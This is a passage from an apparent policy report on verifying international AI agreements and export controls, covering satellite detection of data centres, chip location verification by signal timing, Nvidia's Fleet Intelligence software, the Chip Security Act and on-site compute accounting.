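A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is difficult to hide. Satellites can still find most sites with 10,000, because the building is small for the heat it produces and its cooling towers stand in tall arrays on the ground. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array next to a building of 2,000 square metres looks unusual.

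Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, which is the main reason the signature fades below that level. A 1-megawatt site typically uses air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also cool hospitals and mid-size offices. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary condensers outside. Packaged air-conditioning units of this kind serve 43% of American commercial buildings.

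The statistics don't clearly distinguish the two middle sizes. Central chillers appear on just 3% of American commercial buildings, the same percentage as for cooling towers on smaller buildings, so by that measure a 1-megawatt site would be as unusual as a 10-megawatt one. The stronger argument is that a large array of cooling towers suits few other purposes, while a modest chiller has an obvious explanation on almost any building.

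Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show the same equipment, and the aircraft need permission to fly over the site. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, even underground. These sensors have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspected site but aren't suitable for searching a whole country.

How much computing fits under the 10-megawatt threshold also depends on the chips. The largest site in Epoch AI's catalogue, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of IT power. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would support about 11,800 H100-equivalents. At Horinger's ratio, it would support about 4,800, partly because Huawei's chips are less efficient. As chips improve, an owner can fit more computing into a building that satellites might miss.

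Whether that matters depends on what a rule prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposed international agreements. The strictest agreement, which Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for cloud tenants, 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in 29 days, in a building that satellite surveillance would probably miss. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost eight years to reach that limit, and one with 100,000 would need less than ten months. Satellite surveillance could therefore help enforce the looser agreements fairly well but would leave a large gap in enforcement of the strictest one.

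### The study behind the 10-megawatt figure

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their key threshold rests on a single open study, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, of an image classifier that judges from a picture whether a building is a data centre. They report that the classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

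This supports the general pattern but not a precise threshold. All four missed sites were at or below 3.2 megawatts, and the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's performance could drop sharply anywhere in that range. Four misses are also very few. A classifier that detected half of such small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites the sample included. If the classifier found 10 out of 10 sites, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, compared with 3% if it found 100 out of 100. They also do not report a false alarm rate, which an auditor would need before searching a whole country.

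The choice of sites may also make the result look better than it is. Researchers can test a classifier only on data centres that somebody has already located, and those are probably easier to recognise than the ones nobody has found. But one open study doesn't establish the smallest size that anyone can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish.

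### Nine real finds among 209

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false leads when hidden sites are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 20,000 candidate sites, of which 10 are hidden data centres. The classifier detects 90% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag

10 × 0.90 = 9 hidden sites and 19,990 × 0.01 = about 200 ordinary ones.

Only 9 of the 209 flagged sites, or about 4%, are undeclared data centres. Reducing the number of candidates or the false-alarm rate would greatly increase that share.

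| Candidate sites, including 10 hidden | False-alarm rate | Real finds | False finds | Real share of flagged sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |

The number of candidates rises steeply as the minimum size falls. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, though it probably left some out. For those above 0.1 megawatts, the range is 10,000 to 30,000, not counting the supermarkets and cold stores that look similar. An auditor who searches for smaller sites therefore gets more false alarms, and the classifier also misses more real data centres.

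A second, independent check can remove most of the false leads. Suppose the auditor asks utilities about the 209 flagged sites, and that a high, steady load appears at 90% of the hidden data centres and 5% of the other sites. About 8 hidden data centres and 10 false leads would remain, so nearly half of the remaining sites would be real finds. The order of the checks matters because requesting electricity records for 209 addresses is much easier than requesting them for 20,000.

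The second check works this well only if the false alarms have unrelated causes. If most of the 200 are legitimate data centres, they will also have a steady load, and almost all will pass. The auditor should therefore first use Epoch AI's catalogue to remove known sites from the list. Nuclear inspectors combine evidence similarly. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what governments declare and to plan its inspections, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes.

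Together, the two checks would still miss about 2 of the 10 hidden sites. The auditor would not know this, because in a real search nobody knows beforehand how many sites are hidden.

### When an owner tries to hide

All these detection rates assume an owner who makes no effort to hide the site, and deliberate concealment lowers them at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They describe the subject as under-investigated, so this range is a judgement rather than a measurement. The number of chips unaccounted for sets only a loose upper bound, on the order of a million.

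A hidden site still needs people to build and run it, and some of them may talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods, which include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but its value depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are. A small site has fewer staff, so it is harder to find this way too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes relying more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings.

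### From a building to its controller

Locating a data centre does not show who controls it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about three quarters of the computing performance in its database, but cautioned that many of the systems could be used remotely.

Epoch AI sometimes cannot identify who uses a data centre, even one it has studied closely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google as the owner of the chips but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative", even though both belong to the same group. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe, the developer, published some of the figures on the site's power and GPUs. A satellite image would look the same if OpenAI left and another tenant took over.

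An auditor who finds an unknown site can start with the names on its land records, permits and electricity bills. If those names belong to a special-purpose company or a contractor, the auditor has to trace its shareholders, lenders and customers. The construction dates help with the tracing. For example, if a building's fans start running in August, the auditor can look for large chip deliveries in the months before, and for loans secured on equipment at about the same time.

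Misidentifying the owner can also distort the estimate of computing capacity. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the presumed owner had recently bought. Suppose a 170-megawatt data centre appears to belong to a company that uses Huawei chips. At Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power, it would have about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If an undisclosed owner had filled it with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it would have about 200,000, and the building could look the same from above.

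## What chip tracking and inspections can verify

Satellite images can lead an auditor to a building full of AI chips, but they can't show whether a few hundred of the chips have since been removed. To check whether particular chips are still where their owner claims, the auditor has to exchange signals with the chips or go inside and count them. US lawmakers want to require such checks for exported AI chips, and researchers have designed stricter versions for agreements between rival states.

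### Timing a signal

*Location verification* means collecting technical evidence of where a chip is. In the most discussed method, a *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a reply that cryptographically proves its identity, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern GPUs can already prove their identity this way. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

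If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

distance = speed × t / 2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km of the sender. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. In a dispute, the auditor should rely on the larger figure because part of the route could be a radio link, which is faster than fibre. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

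Suppose an exporter says its chips are in Johor, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from them in 3 milliseconds, so the chips must be within 450 km of the server. They can't be in China, because even Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. If somebody moved them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less. A round trip of 40 milliseconds is compatible with any distance up to 6,000 km, so the chips could be in Johor or Shanghai, and the delay could come from a busy network. Because congestion can only lengthen a round trip, the auditor should send many messages and use the fastest reply. If chips that always replied in 3 milliseconds start taking 35, their owner should explain why.

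The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply from the chip in under a millisecond to show that the chip hasn't crossed the border. The chip and network might take longer than that to process the message. Using servers in several places helps, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that locating chips with timed signals is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. This suits export controls, which need to distinguish Malaysia from China but not one street from the next. The result is only as reliable as the chip's security, which may not withstand a determined state. Researchers such as Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are therefore testing ways to recognise a chip by its physical characteristics.

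### Statements, registries and site visits

The least expensive check is a sworn statement by the company that holds the chips. It provides no independent evidence of where the chips are, but a false statement can expose the signer to prosecution. That risk deters an established cloud company, but a front company created for one shipment has less to lose because it can close before anyone asks for a second statement.

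A *chip registry* is a central list of serial numbers. Sellers record each chip's buyer, and owners record later moves, sales and disposals. An auditor can use the registry to see which chips should exist and who has to account for each one, but someone still has to check that the entries are true.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | Who takes legal responsibility for a claim | Whether the claim is true |
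| Chip registry | Which chips should exist, and who must account for them | Where the chips really are |
| Timed signal | That a working chip is within a certain distance | Chips that are switched off, boxed or offline |
| Site visit | That the chips were in the building that day | Anything that happens afterwards |

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that timed signals offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. This gap matters because smugglers often take chips before anyone installs them. The method probably won't locate a chip diverted to Shenzhen, for example, because its new owner has no reason to connect it to a landmark server.

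A chip's failure to respond can be useful evidence if the registry sets a deadline for each chip's first response. Suppose a seller ships 5,000 chips to Jakarta in March, and the buyer has until the end of June to connect them. If only 4,100 have responded by then, an inspector can ask to see the other 900. They may be in a warehouse because the building isn't ready, but the buyer should then be able to show them to the inspector.

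Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US officials secretly placed physical trackers in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. A tracker can show where a crate went even if nobody switches on the chips inside. But officials have to choose the right shipment beforehand, so this method suits a criminal investigation better than an audit of a whole industry.

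### CSET's cost comparison

In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares the methods as tools for enforcing export controls. The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise summarised the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner (2026).

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) examined physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and three ways for a chip to report its location: GPS, the network it connects to, and timed signals. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four of its criteria, which included security, accuracy and verifiability. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Security is hard to achieve at a distance. In a video inspection,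 for example, IAPS notes that the party under inspection could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to calculate how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In these simulations, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

Suppose a company has sold 400,000 chips to 200 foreign sites, and a visit to one site costs $25,000. Visiting every site once a year would cost $5 million. Transformer gives an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, so 200 servers would also cost $5 million a year. The servers could check every connected chip daily, while inspectors would see each chip at most once a year.

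Estimates of the total cost differ widely. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Based on Transformer's figures, the servers alone would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is roughly the price of 400 chips at $30,000 each, so server costs are a weak argument against the method.

Following up alarms could be a bigger problem. If one chip in a thousand is offline for repairs on any given day, 400 of the 400,000 will fail to respond for an innocent reason. An auditor would do better to look for large groups of chips that stop responding together and stay offline for weeks. Feldgoise describes the results as leads for investigators and recommends reserving physical inspections for follow-up. He also acknowledges that timed signals have serious limitations. They might deter some smuggling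 by making it more expensive, but he considers the size of that effect unknowable.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers install a program on their servers that reads data about the chips' condition and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program is open source and can only read data. It works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

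An Nvidia official quoted in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* said Nvidia's location software could estimate where a chip is by measuring delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the software unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

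That objection is now weaker. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol before becoming official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November it announced a broader requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these companies will use the software to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

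The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would equal about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2% of the world total at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not announced a timetable for the new requirement or said how auditors will verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for a customer that refuses.

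Who can see the results also matters. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can see when its chips appear in a prohibited region, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. If the customer decides what to share, the software's results are closer to a well-documented company statement than to an independent check. An auditor would want a direct feed of the original timing data, or at least the right to run the test from a server that neither Nvidia nor the customer controls.

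Nvidia's defence of Megaspeed shows how a chip count can go out of date. Tom's Hardware quotes Jensen Huang as saying, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." The same article reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract in April 2026 and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity. Huang's statement gives no date for the count. If Nvidia counted the chips before April, the count would not show where they are now.

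### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make voluntary tracking a legal requirement. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and four members of the House introduced a companion bill six days later. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licence holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had been diverted.

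Later versions gave companies more time and more choice. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee in 2025 required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one. The change matters because an outside inspection can secure a chip without any new feature inside it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic site audits.

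Infobae, which retells reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn statements and location signals as acceptable evidence. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. The Act may therefore accept methods that CSET judged too insecure, unless the Commerce Department sets a higher standard. This flexibility is useful for data centres that are deliberately kept off the internet and so cannot answer a landmark server. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that audits suit such sites.

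Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could move chips back before a visit. She says she has no legal background, but this point does not need one. Suppose an owner has lent out 500 chips and has them back in the building on 70% of days. An announced visit will never find them missing. Four visits on random days, without warning, have a

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

chance of finding them missing at least once. The Commerce Department could require random visits without waiting for Congress to change the text.

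#### Progress through the defence bill

The Act's supporters have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. By 11 November 2026 all three were in the Senate's version, according to The Korea Times. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep them in the final version. The Trump administration had given lawmakers feedback but had not endorsed the bills.

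Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three measures in the final package. House and Senate leaders had already approved them, and people familiar with the negotiations said the bills had changed very little. Before the Act could become law, both houses still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one looked likely to pass. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, published the same day, the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

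Critics have objected to both the Act and this route. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that attaching the proposal to a defence bill prevents proper debate. That criticism is fair because the proposal could affect every foreign buyer of advanced American AI chips, although the proposal had been public for 18 months and had gone through a House committee.

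If the bill becomes law in December 2026 and keeps the committee's deadline, the department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after that. A chip already installed in Johor that stays with the same owner would apparently not need a mechanism.

#### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives in private, they said that of course they could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about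 his account.

Foster's account is one side's memory of a private conversation, so it is weak evidence by itself, but there is better evidence on the record. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with Foster that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has since required a group of foreign customers to use its own tool, which suggests that the technology works.

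The association's objection may still be partly right. A system that can locate 100,000 chips owned by cooperative customers may fail against an owner who is trying to deceive it, and nobody has tested one industry-wide. The trade groups want such a test before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. A sensible compromise would start with new chips sold to neoclouds in countries where diversion is common, then publish how often the system loses track of a chip or raises a false alarm.

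The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are less robust than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It argues that the checks would still deter large projects, because a smuggler who filled a data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive for a cluster of 10,000 chips but much less so for eight chips smuggled in a suitcase.

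The Act would let officials locate chips but not disable them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before operating.

### Inspections under an international agreement

Officials enforcing export controls mostly have to catch companies and smugglers, but inspectors under an international agreement might have to catch a government, which can order its companies to lie and can keep foreigners out of its buildings. However, the government would have accepted inspections when it signed the agreement, so the inspectors could have far more access than a journalist or a US official abroad.

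Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions. Inspectors must determine whether a country's data centres really did the work it declared, whether that work complied with the rules, whether known data centres did undeclared work during unreported hours, and whether hidden data centres did any. The scheme covers large-scale activity, meaning thousands of AI chips used for several months, and deliberately excludes smaller users.

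Scher and Thiergart start with declarations, in which each country reports its data centres and chips. Inspectors visit to count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove one unnoticed. Routine inspections then check the declared sites repeatedly. A *challenge inspection* lets inspectors demand access to a site they suspect, declared or not. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a host's refusal conceals a violation, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

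Of the eight schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven provide for on-site inspectors and seven for a registry of chip locations. Six include challenge inspections, five protect whistleblowers, and only three call for rerunning declared work. The schemes are not independent of each other, because some researchers helped write more than one.

#### Checking what the chips did

The basic method for checking a declared data centre is *compute accounting*. The operator lists every job its chips ran, and inspectors verify as many as they can. The unverified chip-hours are the most that could have gone to secret work.

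Suppose a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents runs for 90 days, which gives it 21.6 million chip-hours. The inspectors verify 20 million of them. At the 40% utilisation used earlier, each chip-hour provides about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the other 1.6 million could have provided

1.6 million × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ = 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The computing possible in the unaccounted chip-hours is far too little to break an agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but it is more than twice the limit in the strictest proposal, 10²⁴. To rule out a violation of that stricter limit, inspectors would have to account for almost 97% of the chip-hours at this site, and do the same at every other site whose unaccounted hours could contribute to the same training run.

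They also need to know that the declared jobs are real. One way is to rerun parts of them on other computers and compare the results. Suppose the operator splits a training run into 10,000 recorded segments and has faked 200 of them to hide other work. If the inspectors rerun 150 segments at random, their chance of choosing at least one fake is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 95%,

and they need only 1.5% of the original computing. The difficulty is finding a computer to use. The owner won't send its most valuable model to the inspectors' country, and the inspectors can't trust a machine that the owner supplies. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a *mutually trusted data centre*, which both sides consider secure, and they call it a tall order. The same calculation can also give slightly different answers on two runs, so the inspectors need a reliable way to distinguish ordinary variation from a false record.

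External devices could give inspectors evidence that does not depend on the operator's records. A *network tap* copies the data that chips exchange, and power meters show how heavily the chips are being used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops a way to record a cluster's traffic as raw evidence of how the operator used the cluster. The paper does not cover how to determine whether the work was legal or how to find undeclared chips, so inspectors would need other methods for both.

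Another option is to make forbidden work impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. If each chip produced 1,000 short pieces of text a second at four bytes each, the group would need about 4 megabits a second. The two clusters in the earlier cloud example needed 80,000 megabits a second, or 160 if they exchanged updates 500 times less often. A limit of 10 megabits a second would allow the chatbot's traffic but block training at either rate. Better methods for training across distant sites could narrow the gap between what training and the chatbot need.

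#### People as a source of evidence

Baker and colleagues recommend encouraging whistleblowers through programmes with a narrow scope and confidential reporting. They also recommend that inspectors interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. The chances are not actually independent, because a government that frightens one engineer into silence will probably frighten the others too.

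The United States could use informants against chip smugglers without an international agreement. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would reward people who report smuggling.

#### What exists and what needs development

| Element | State of development |
|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Ready, if the host grants access |
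| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready, though their success rate is uncertain |
| Timed location signals | In commercial use, but not proven against a hostile state |
| Compute accounting with power meters | Needs better estimates of how much power each type of work uses |
| Network taps | Need suitable devices and tests that can detect false declarations |
| Rerunning declared work | Needs mutually trusted computers |
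| Secure processors attached to chips | One version could be ready for retrofitting in less than two years of work |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research. Yet they think countries with enough political will could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For instance, inspectors who can stand in the data hall and watch the chips do not need a chip that can prove its own location. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and external devices until researchers have made substantial progress. A near-term regime would therefore depend on visits and people, which governments may find most intrusive.

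### Tracking chips instead of searching for data centres

Scher and Thiergart would rather have inspectors follow chips from the factory to learn where data centres are than look for data centres first and count the chips inside. This is partly because small data centres are hard to find and partly because better training methods will let several of them work together as one. Chips also come through a narrow supply chain that inspectors can watch.

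Koopmanschap and Barten outline a scheme in which inspectors would follow every new AI chip through fabrication, testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored building. The scheme would still work if a future agreement prohibited much smaller training runs, because inspectors would follow each chip regardless of the building's size. If tracking broke down, countries could in the worst case halt production at the few factories involved. Secretly building a factory for leading AI chips is not yet a realistic way to evade the scheme, because such a factory is too large and complex.

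Tracking is weakest for chips that companies have already sold. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made before tracking began will make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. But their number would hardly fall at first, and by the earlier extrapolation it could already be about 40 million H100-equivalents. A country that hid a thousandth of them would have 40,000. Inspectors would therefore still need to search for hidden sites containing these older chips, and Scher and Thiergart want them to monitor both old and new chips.

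Tracking also depends on the factories' cooperation. The United States and its allies could set up a registry for chips from TSMC, but it would not include processors that Chinese factories make for Huawei. An agreement covering those processors would need inspectors in the Chinese factories.

### Questions that a location leaves open

In the hypothetical case at the start, a landmark server in Oslo would get the same quick replies from the 4,000 chips even if the New York fund took them over from the leasing company, or if the Toronto tenant began working for an undisclosed backer. Tech Policy Press makes a similar criticism of the Chip Security Act, noting that a chip in Singapore could serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

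A registry could include fields for the lender and the tenant, but it would depend on truthful entries, which timed signals can't verify. Inspectors who examine the computing work can learn what kind of model the chips are training, but they need contracts and payment records to find out for whom. Location data is most useful for ruling out possibilities. For example, if location checks placed every chip that Megaspeed bought in Malaysia throughout 2025, investigators could stop looking for smuggled servers and concentrate on Alibaba's remote use.

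These checks are more limited on older chips. Nvidia's software supports Hopper chips but offers cryptographic identity checks only for later generations, though the H100 demonstrations suggest that more is possible on Hopper. In December 2025, Nvidia was still exploring support for Ampere, the generation that includes the A100. It has not announced a way to check chips whose owners never install the software. External devices could check some of these chips, but only where inspectors can attach the devices.

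Inspectors may be denied access in friendly countries too. A cloud company's customers may forbid visitors near their machines, and a government may keep foreigners out of a building that is also used for military work. Companies are particularly wary of checks on what their chips are doing. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the industry council ITI objected to the mention of "workload verification methods" in one version of the bill, which it feared would increase foreign customers' worries about American technology. An operator might let inspectors count its chips but not examine what the chips are doing, which is the more important question.

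### Trust in the verifier

A check convinces only people who trust whoever carried it out. Nvidia knows the most about how its chips work, but it earns money by selling them, so a rival or a regulator would hesitate to accept its word that none are missing. Nvidia also faces suspicion in China, where regulators summoned it in July 2025 over claims that it could track and remotely disable its H20 chips, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denies that its chips have such back doors.

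The Chinese concern has some basis, even if the claim about the H20 is wrong. A government that can locate every advanced chip in another country knows a lot about that country's AI industry, and Foster's next bill would go further by making chips' operation depend on a licence. The current Act separates location checks from any power to disable chips, which should make the checks easier for foreign buyers to accept. Where an agreement does include such a power, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

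Baker and colleagues recommend that rivals check each other using devices that both sides have examined and that reveal as little as possible about the models and data. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* argues for neutral verification bodies and warns that no single technique can establish that hardware is trustworthy. Such a body would need engineers who understand the latest chips but do not depend on the companies that make them, and there are few of these engineers. It would also need its own landmark servers and the right to choose which serial numbers to inspect.
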